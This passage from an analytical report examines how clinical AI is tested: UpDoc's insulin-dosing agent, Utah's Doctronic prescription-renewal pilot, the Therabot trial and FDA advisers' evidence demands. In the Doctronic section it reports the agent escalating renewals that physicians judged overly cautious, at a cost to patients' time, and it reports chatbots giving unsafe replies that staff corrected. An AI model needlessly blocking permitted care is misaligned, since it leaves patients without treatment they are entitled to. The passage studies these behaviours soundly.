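There is a good case for confining the language model in this way, because a model that never sets the dose cannot invent one. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports research by the company Doximity that found many dosing errors in general AI models. Doximity has an interest in the result because it has its own dose-checking tool, but even a modest error rate would be hard to accept with insulin. In UpDoc, the limit on each change, the clinician's maximum dose and the locks stay in force however badly a conversation goes. The design also makes testing easier, because only a few facts pass from the conversation to the calculation.

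The calculation is right only if those facts are right. Innolitics argues that the main risk has moved from a model that makes up a dose to one that extracts or passes on the wrong information. Suppose the rules average three morning readings of 110, 115 and 120. The average is 115, which is within the target range, so the dose should stay the same. If the agent records the first reading as 210, the average becomes 148 and the rules may call for more insulin, so software that passed every dosing test could still give the wrong instruction.

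The 20% limit makes a single error of this kind much less dangerous, but it protects less against repeated errors, for instance if the agent regularly misunderstands a particular patient. Four 20% increases in a row would double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). This could happen in about ten days at the shortest interval, unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first.

A missed symptom is harder to contain because the lock works only if the agent records the symptom. A patient may report feeling "a bit wobbly since breakfast" while giving a reading. If the agent treats this as small talk, the calculation proceeds as though the patient were well.

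Errors can also occur when the dose is communicated to the patient. For example, the rules may compute 14 units and the patient may hear 40. The limit applies only to the computed dose, so it doesn't prevent this error, but the patient can check the current instructions in the app.

Patients may also ask questions that no plan covers, such as whether to take insulin before a fasting blood test or what to do after injecting the same dose twice. The safe reply may be to refer the patient to the clinic, but the fixed rules do not generate that reply, and the FDA's summary has no pass mark for it.

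Much of this could be tested against exact criteria, though the advice outside the plan is hard to reduce to a simple score. A tester who knows what a patient said can compare it with what the agent recorded and count the mentioned symptoms it missed. The company may have set thresholds for such errors in its confidential application.

Human supervision provides some protection for now. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians still double-check the system where hospitals have introduced it, because real-world settings always contain unknowns. The conditions for use in the FDA's summary limit the app to prescription use and exclude patients with type 1 diabetes, but they do not require physicians to double-check it. Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer called the clearance "an important factor" in the decision to try the product, IntuitionLabs reports. A hospital can reasonably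 rely on the clearance for the dose calculation, but it would need to run its own tests of the conversation.

Companies have strong reasons to widen the model's role. The law firm Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, expects each later product to let the model make a little more of the decision. UpDoc's launch announcement already describes an agent that also arranges laboratory tests. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. If a future model chooses the treatment itself, dosing software with a perfect score will no longer limit the harm the model can do.

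## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an agent from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, most of them for chronic conditions. UpDoc's language model passes a patient's readings to fixed rules that set the dose, but Doctronic's agent makes the clinical judgement of whether a patient should keep taking a drug. Medical Economics (2026) reported that state officials called the Utah programme the first in the US in which an AI system could legally take part in such decisions.

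Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize prescription renewals. It made an exception through its regulatory sandbox, which relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time so officials can see how its product performs.

### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft but was signed in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not penalize Doctronic for letting software authorize prescription renewals, nor will it penalize the physicians named on them. Patients keep their right to sue.

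A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects, and asks about the patient's other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a dose. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the agent must pass the patient to a physician. The list of renewable drugs excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, but includes antidepressants, diabetes pills and blood thinners.

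The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

A staged release like this limits how many patients an undetected fault can affect while evidence accumulates. But a case count sets only the amount of testing, so someone still has to decide which results are good enough to move to the next stage.

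### A count without a pass mark

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the original threshold for moving to the second phase was 250 patients or 250 prescriptions. The signed agreement specifies patients, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group.

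Counting prescriptions is a weaker test than counting patients, because one person with several conditions can supply three or four prescriptions. The new rule is still stricter overall. Under the old one, blood thinners could have reached the second phase based on 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, Doctronic now needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before every class reaches that phase. Grouping does not solve the problem entirely, because the class that contains blood thinners also contains aspirin, and aspirin renewals would provide little evidence about the riskier drugs.

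Neither version requires a particular agreement rate or error rate. The benchmarks in the agreement include a "physician concordance rate", the share of requests approved and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy, but the agreement gives no value for any of them. The office must approve the move to the second phase, so it can hold Doctronic back after a bad result, but no particular result obliges it to do so.

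Utah has set numerical thresholds for a later pilot, in which Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric drugs. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. These thresholds appear to apply to the observed agreement rate, in which case the first allows up to four disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would then have about a one in eight chance of meeting it. If the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound had to exceed 98% instead, only one disagreement would be allowed.

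### The evidence before the launch

In its application to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

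The treatment plans matched in 496 of 500 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 98.0% to 99.8%. This estimate is precise, but it measures agreement in urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care clinician usually treats a new complaint, such as a sore throat, based on current symptoms. Someone renewing a blood pressure drug has to consider whether the patient's kidneys still tolerate it, which the patient may not be able to feel. The study therefore only justifies testing the agent on renewals.

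### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of these recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that they wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, in the other 9%. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. The physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

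Multiplying these percentages gives a picture of all requests, on the assumption that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Agent escalated | 8.7% | 19.3% | 28% |
| Total | 74.2% | 25.8% | 100% |

The 6.5% matters most for safety, because in those cases the agent would have sent a prescription to the pharmacy when the physician would not yet have done so. The 8.7% are cases of overcaution, which take up patients' time. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be reasonable, but the tuned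 system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians reviewed, and the agreement does not restart the count after such a change.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size, so readers can't calculate the confidence interval for the 91%. The interval would be about 84% to 95% if the physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, 86% to 94% if they reviewed 180 (72% of 250 requests), and 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

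The state also reported a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which the first or second physician thought the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If each physician objected to a random 9% of renewals, the same procedure would produce a figure of 99.2% (1 − 0.09²), however good or bad the agent was. The second physicians upheld about a third of the objections, far more than the 9% expected by chance, which suggests that some of the first physicians' concerns were real.

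Whether the agent passes could depend on which figure is used, 91% or 97%. Under the 95% threshold that Utah has since set for an acne pilot, the agent would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. It would miss Legion's 98% threshold either way, though that threshold may be too demanding for Doctronic because Legion's drugs are a narrower and perhaps easier set. The state should have chosen the threshold, and how to count disagreements, before it saw the data.

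### What physician agreement measures

Agreement with a physician is a practical endpoint because a reviewer can judge every case within minutes, whereas the harm from a renewal that slowly damages a patient's kidneys may take months to show up. But agreement measures how often the agent matches the reviewers' judgement, and an agent with a high agreement rate can still fail in several ways.

The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the agent had collected. If a patient on a blood thinner has noticed black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the agent's questions don't reveal this, the physician sees no warning sign in the history and agrees with the renewal. Under the agreement with the state, reviewers are supposed to assess how accurately the agent takes histories, but the published percentages don't measure this. To measure it, a physician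 would have to question some of the patients again without seeing the agent's notes.

High agreement is also easy to reach when most requests deserve approval. Based on the table, a program that approved every request would match the physicians 74% of the time. The agent matched them on 85% of requests (65.5% plus 19.3%). Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, is about 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, though it sounds less impressive than a figure of 91% or 97%.

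Requiring total agreement would be unreasonable because physicians disagree with each other. For example, one may accept a kidney test from ten months ago while another wants a new one. In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a much better benchmark than 100%, but the errors can differ even when the rates are equal. Two physicians may disagree mostly about borderline cases, while an agent may agree on those and occasionally miss something obvious.

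The reviewers' employer, Doctronic, also had an interest in the result. Its physicians could lean towards its agent without being dishonest, since they may share its protocols and were reviewing recommendations it had already made. Doctronic also supplied the risk analysis of the disagreements, using a previously published rating scheme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

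None of these measures shows whether patients do better. According to the same page, written about three months after the launch, the office does not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The most relevant outcomes would be the number of days patients go without their medicine, along with hospital admissions and harmful drug reactions.

### What 250 and 1,000 cases can show

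By the rule of three, if 250 independent cases produce no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 1.2%. For 1,000 cases, it is 0.3%. If neither phase produced a severe failure, the bound for all 1,250 cases would be 0.24%. At that rate, a service renewing 100,000 prescriptions a year could make 240 severe errors annually. Under the amended rule, each medication group enters the second phase with an upper bound of 1.2% at best.

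These bounds apply only if reviewers recognize every severe failure. The status page lists no serious safety incidents, which is reassuring about the supervised service but is much weaker evidence of the agent's safety. In the first phase, a physician should stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient, so the relevant count is of all dangerous recommendations, including those the physician caught.

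The second phase offers less protection, because a patient may have collected the drug before anyone reviews the case. In the third phase, most errors would never be reviewed. Suppose the agent makes one severe error per 1,000 renewals and handles 10,000 renewals a year. With 5% sampling, the chance that reviewers see none of the ten errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 10% sampling, it is about 35%. Sampling can detect a general decline in quality, but it is poorly suited to finding rare severe errors. The pilot has to rely on complaints, pharmacists and the company's automated monitoring to catch those.

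Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to this design in a letter to the office, citing recent medical scholarship on how human review becomes episodic in such pilots. Review becomes episodic in any staged release that works as planned. Whether that is acceptable depends on the evidence from the earlier phases, and 1,250 cases provide little evidence about severe errors.

### The medical board's objection

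In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting, new drugs can interact with old ones, and patients who refill without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

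The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) and the AI office said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

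The point about physician approval is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it does not address the board's worry about the later phases. The promise about benchmarks is hard to assess because the benchmarks have no values. The state did invite the board to examine the agreement rates, and the two later formed a joint working group.

One of the main clinical disputes was whether the agent should have access to a patient's health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepts that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. A recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, for example, matters for someone who takes a common type of antidepressant. The office also concedes that missing information does the most harm in the care of chronic disease, which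 is what the pilot covers.

The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to patients' records. It argued that ordinary renewals often involve no careful reassessment either. Covering clinicians approve refill requests from a queue, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and document the reason if they decline.

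The board judges Doctronic against a clinician who reassesses the patient properly, while the office judges it against the hurried approval that many patients get, or no renewal at all. The office's comparator is more realistic for a decision about access to care, but the office has not measured it, and acknowledges in its memorandum that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. A fair test would send the same requests to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics, and have outside physicians with the full records judge both sets of decisions.

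The office's memorandum also undercuts part of its own case. The office argues that compulsory record access would add little safety because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposes sensible laboratory checks for some drugs on the list. Doctronic would need current laboratory values before renewing certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

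The memorandum also proposes that the agent ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal of a blood thinner, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is yes. The office told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company could not be liable for malpractice. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

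The office has also started an independent review of Doctronic's data. The review will address the company physicians' conflict of interest only if the outside reviewers judge the cases themselves. Confirming that the physicians agreed 91% of the time would not show whether they were right to agree.

### First prescriptions and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will issue initial prescriptions for acne. The AI office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end the same month unless the office extended it.

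A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug. Nolla's pilot compensates by giving the agent a much narrower task, which is to choose among preapproved topical treatments using photographs of the face and structured questions. The agent must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. According to the same article, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and finally checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians approve every prescription,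 but looser later stages, with weekly reviews in the second and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third.

The FAQ also gives a pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. Before Nolla can apply to leave the first stage, physicians must agree with the agent at least 95% of the time, and the agent must have missed no hard stops. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that rules out an automated prescription. Like the glucose monitor rule, this standard allows some ordinary disagreements but no errors of a dangerous kind.

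Zero missed hard stops is stronger evidence when more patients had a hard stop. If 30 did, the result only rules out a miss rate above about 10%, no matter how many healthy adults with mild acne the agent also treated. The 95% agreement rate is also imprecise in a small sample. With 95 agreements among 100 patients, the confidence interval runs from 89% to 98%.

Meeting the state's criteria may also not satisfy federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

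## A therapy chatbot for depression: the Therabot trial and the FDA's advisers

Utah's pilots measure how often an agent agrees with physicians, which does not show whether patients improve. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested whether patients improved with Therabot, a generative chatbot that conducts psychotherapy in typed conversations. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019. Early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write new training material based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to recognize and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

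### The trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Within each of the three groups, they randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot users received daily prompts to chat. They then kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

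In all three groups, symptoms had fallen significantly more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average reductions among Therabot users as 51% for depressive symptoms, 31% for anxiety symptoms and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without Therabot, so these percentages likely overstate the chatbot's effect.

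Participants also used Therabot, and low use is a common failing of digital mental health tools. Of those offered it, 95% tried it. They sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it. On a questionnaire about the working relationship between patient and therapist, they gave ratings that Heinz and colleagues consider comparable to those in ordinary outpatient therapy. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* describes the reductions in symptoms as comparable to those from human therapy for some conditions. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so both comparisons depend on other studies with other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a direct comparison with in-person therapy of similar duration.

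### Staff read every message

Jacobson later told the FDA's advisers that staff had monitored all messages in near real time. A classifier, a program that sorts messages by type, checked messages for signs of a crisis and offered the user ways to get help. Staff also reviewed every message and assessed the risk when necessary, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

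The trial's results therefore apply to Therabot used under supervision. Nobody knows how the 15 safety incidents would have ended if Therabot had been the users' only contact.

Thirteen corrections can seem like many or few, depending on whether they are counted per message or per user. If half of the participants had Therabot, they sent about 27,000 messages in total, so there was about one correction per 2,100 messages, or one for every eight users. A developer comparing two versions might prefer the rate per message, but the rate per user is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to recommend the chatbot. An acceptance criterion has to specify which rate it limits.

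Supervision this close would be hard to keep up in a large service. If 100,000 people each sent 260 messages in four weeks, staff would have 26 million messages to read. At ten seconds each, that would take about 72,000 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work for 450 people.

A developer who wants to do without the readers needs evidence about the chatbot alone. One fairly safe way to get it is to keep the readers during the trial, then have independent clinicians judge what would have happened in each incident if the readers had not been there. The clinicians could also count the crises that staff noticed and the classifier missed. Even if the classifier had caught all 15 of the Therabot incidents, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 18%.

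### How a waiting list flatters a treatment

People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and many then improve whatever they do. A waiting list corrects for this, because people on it also improve with time, but it does not correct for the benefits of attention, a daily routine or expecting to get better. People on the list may also put off seeking other help because they know that the chatbot is coming. Participants also know which group they are in, which may influence how they rate their own symptoms.

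The following invented example shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. It uses the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores for worse depression. Suppose the chatbot's users start at 16 and improve by 6 points on average. The effect size is the chatbot's advantage over the comparison group divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), which is 6 points here. The last column gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, from the formula n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)².

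| Comparator | Average improvement with the comparator | Chatbot's advantage | Effect size | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 3 points | 3 points | 0.50 | 63 |
| Usual care from a family doctor | 4.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.25 | about 250 |
| Non-AI self-help program | 5.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.08 | about 2,260 |

The chatbot's users do equally well in every row. A developer who compares the chatbot with a waiting list instead of the self-help program gets a result that looks six times as good, and needs far fewer participants for the trial.

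A waiting list can be a fair comparator when patients would otherwise have to wait. The first row is therefore useful to a clinic that cannot see new patients for three months, but an insurer that already pays for a self-help program should look at the last row. Trials large enough for the middle row are feasible. *A Digital Depression Treatment Program for Adults Treated in Primary Care* (Diaz, 2025) reports one with 649 adults.

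### Later trials with tougher comparators

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes close to a real version of this example. The researchers assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a generative chatbot designed for a form of brief therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no intervention. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced PHQ-9 scores relative to no intervention by almost the same amount, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT.

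Given the ChatGPT group's results, the benefit may have come from talking regularly to any capable chatbot, or from having something to do three times a week, rather than from ChatMind's therapeutic design. Without that group, the trial would have appeared to support the design. However, the trial does not prove that the two chatbots are equally good. With groups of 44 and 60 people, the 95% interval for the difference between the chatbots extends about 0.4 in either direction, and only 17 of the 44 ChatMind users completed all their sessions. Neither chatbot produced a significant benefit on a second depression scale, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life.

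A much larger trial compared Kai, a conversational AI platform, with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, enrolled 995 Israeli university students who reported psychological distress. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy, on a scale from 0 to 21, and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore worked no better against anxiety than waiting did, so outperforming it on this outcome was no harder than outperforming the waiting list.

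Group therapy improved well-being more than the waiting list did, and Kai improved it more than group therapy did. Depression scores fell by about 2 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes the depression results as similar to those of group therapy. Like Therabot, Kai had human backup. A support team was available at all hours, and the system alerted the team to signs of acute distress, according to EurekAlert! (2026).

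A trial can also compare two versions of the same product. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-week, double-blind trial of the chatbot Woebot in 160 adults. Half got a version with generative AI, and half got a version that followed fixed rules. Since both groups chatted with Woebot, any difference between them should come from the generative AI. The design is good, but two weeks is too short to learn much about treating depression.

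*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was modest, at 0.21 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6. The 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.41, and a more cautious statistical method widened it to include zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed participants for longer than three months.

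Another meta-analysis, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, groups trials in university students by comparator. Chatbots had an effect of 0.41 on depression against inactive or low-intensity controls. They showed no reliable advantage in two comparisons with other conversational programs, but the combined interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large disadvantage. This pattern would be expected if weak comparators inflate the results, though five comparisons in all are too few to be sure.

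Longer trials may also have disappointing results. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year in a trial with new and expectant mothers. Therabot may well be better than the average chatbot, since its makers spent years on the training material, but its trial cannot confirm this because no participant used another chatbot.

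### Meaningful change, exclusions and stopping rules

A large trial can detect a difference too small for any patient to notice, so trial planners also define a clinically meaningful change, the smallest improvement that matters to a patient. For the PHQ-9, clinicians often use 5 points.

That figure applies to individuals, so a treatment whose average advantage is below 5 points can still be worthwhile. In the invented example, the chatbot's average advantage over the waiting list is 3 points. If individual changes follow a bell curve, 57% of its users improve by at least 5 points, compared with 37% of people on the waiting list, so one extra person in five improves meaningfully. The self-help program's share is 53%, so only about one extra person in 30 improves meaningfully with the chatbot than with that program. Patients and doctors could judge a pass mark based on these shares more easily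 than an effect size. The trial should also report how many people got worse by 5 points or more, because an average can hide them.

Exclusion criteria determine whom the results apply to. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. This was a sensible precaution in a small pilot, but the results therefore provide little evidence about patients with serious depression. Excluding people with suicidal thoughts creates a similar problem, because the trial then includes few conversations in which a bad reply could be fatal. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that later-stage trials should include people with several disorders at once, since patients often have more than one.

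A trial that enrolls people at higher risk needs someone who can stop it. Large clinical trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who review the results as they accumulate. A stopping rule, set before the trial begins, defines when the board should recommend ending it.

Suppose the rule is to stop the trial if three or more of the first 100 users have a serious incident. If the true risk is 1% per user, the rule has an 8% chance of stopping the trial unnecessarily. If the true risk is 5%, the rule has an 88% chance of stopping the trial. The planners can adjust the rule until they find both figures acceptable. In a trial like Therabot's, as in Utah's pilot, the count should include dangerous replies that staff corrected in time.

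The board also needs a rule for stopping the trial early if the treatment appears to work. If researchers test for a benefit five times during a trial, each time at the usual 5% level, an ineffective treatment has about a 14% chance of passing at least once. Boards therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which had discussed generative devices in general a year earlier, met to discuss mental health. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It had also authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI.

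For the discussion, the FDA (2025) described a hypothetical product and patient. The product is a prescription app, built on a large language model, that treats major depression in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The patient is under growing stress and often cries. They have refused every recommendation to see a therapist but are willing to try software at home.

The committee thought such an app could shorten waiting times and reach people who now get no help. It worried about missed signs of self-harm, unsafe advice, overuse and biases that a widely used product would repeat on a large scale. Before approval, its members wanted:

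- comparators stronger than a waiting list
- as few exclusions as possible
- endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function in daily life
- the false-negative rate for safety events, meaning the share of dangerous situations that the app misses
- testing in steps, starting with oversight by clinicians.

John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, was concerned that many studies of digital mental health tools had used waiting lists or other inactive controls. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates such tools for insurers and health systems, agreed the concern was valid and added that the tools help most when people are not receiving other care. The FDA's hypothetical patient refuses to see a therapist, so the natural comparators would be usual care from a doctor and a self-help program without AI.

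Meeting the demand for a false-negative rate would require a larger trial than Therabot's. To show with 95% confidence that an app misses fewer than 5% of dangerous situations, a trial would need at least 59 such situations, and the app would have to catch them all. Staff in the Therabot trial intervened over safety about once for every seven users. At that rate, and if every intervention involved a real danger, a trial would need about 400 people using the chatbot. It would need more if the app missed one case.

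Therabot's trial fits the committee's first step, since clinicians could intervene at any time. The next step might be to have clinicians see only the conversations the software flags, plus a random sample of the others to find any it should have flagged.

### Higher demands for wider uses

The FDA then asked about three wider uses of the same app. In the first, it would be sold over the counter to people with a diagnosis; in the second, the app itself would diagnose depression; and in the third, it would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The last question was about patients aged 21 or under.

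| Proposed use | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Mild depression only; evidence equivalent to that for supervised use; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
| Diagnosis and treatment without a clinician | All of the above concerns, plus high agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; validated ways to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or escalate when the app is uncertain |
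| Several conditions, without a clinician | A very high standard of evidence; several layers of assessment; validated biological or behavioural markers; long-term research |
| Children and adolescents, by prescription | Large trials in young people; child mental health specialists; strict limits on use; continuous oversight by clinicians |

The increase makes sense, because each step removes a safeguard. A prescription means a doctor has examined the patient and can check on progress. If the app makes the diagnosis, a patient whose depressive symptoms come from a thyroid disorder may talk to it for weeks without getting a blood test.

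A self-diagnosis app that is usually right can also produce many false diagnoses. Suppose one in ten of the people who download the app because they feel sad has major depression, and the app is right 90% of the time for people with and without it. Among 1,000 users, it correctly identifies 90 of the 100 with depression and wrongly diagnoses 90 of the other 900. Half of its diagnoses are false, even though 90% accuracy sounds like high agreement with clinicians.

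The demand for validated markers may, for now, amount to a refusal to allow use with several conditions. Rebecca Haigler, who spoke at the public hearing, pointed out that mental health lacks clear biomarkers. Kintsugi, one of the companies hoping to change that, screens for depression by analysing people's voices. It told the committee that it was preparing a De Novo application.

The committee was more uneasy about young people than about adults at every level. It was open to minors' prescribed use under continuous supervision but expressed "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous use.

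The FDA's minutes contain no numerical threshold for any of these uses, and the committee's phrases allow very different trials. For example, "evidence equivalent to supervised use" could mean a non-inferiority trial that compares the app with and without a clinician. Assuming the same spread of scores as before, such a trial would need about 140 people per group for a margin of 2 points on the PHQ-9, and about 565 for a margin of 1 point. Advisers can hardly be expected to settle such figures in a one-day meeting, but a developer who read the minutes would know which outcomes to measure without knowing what results would be good enough.

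### How strict should the rules be?

Jacobson urged the committee not to expect perfection. He compared therapy chatbots to autonomous vehicles, which are judged against human performance. He also opposed rules that would tie an app to one diagnosis or always require a prescription, because many patients have more than one disorder and the models change quickly. In his view, developers should test their own systems continuously, and the FDA should audit how they do it.

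Using therapists as the benchmark is reasonable, since they make mistakes too and many patients have no therapist. But the comparison is harder to make than in driving, where companies can count crashes per mile. Few therapists have every sentence recorded and checked for dangerous advice, so nobody has a good error rate for a chatbot to match. To produce one, the same judges would have to grade therapists and chatbots without knowing which is which.

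Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, which later objected to Utah's pilot, wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool and noted that the FDA had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence. He also argued that before approving a tool, the agency should examine its model's tendency to change, instead of leaving the problem to later monitoring. He said minors should not have access to autonomous tools until trials have shown them to be safe and effective in adults.

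Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, thought the 510(k) route was inappropriate for these products and wanted randomized trials under the other two routes. She opposed over-the-counter sale for major depression because of the risk of suicide. She also doubted that anyone, especially a short-staffed agency, could properly evaluate a constantly changing system.

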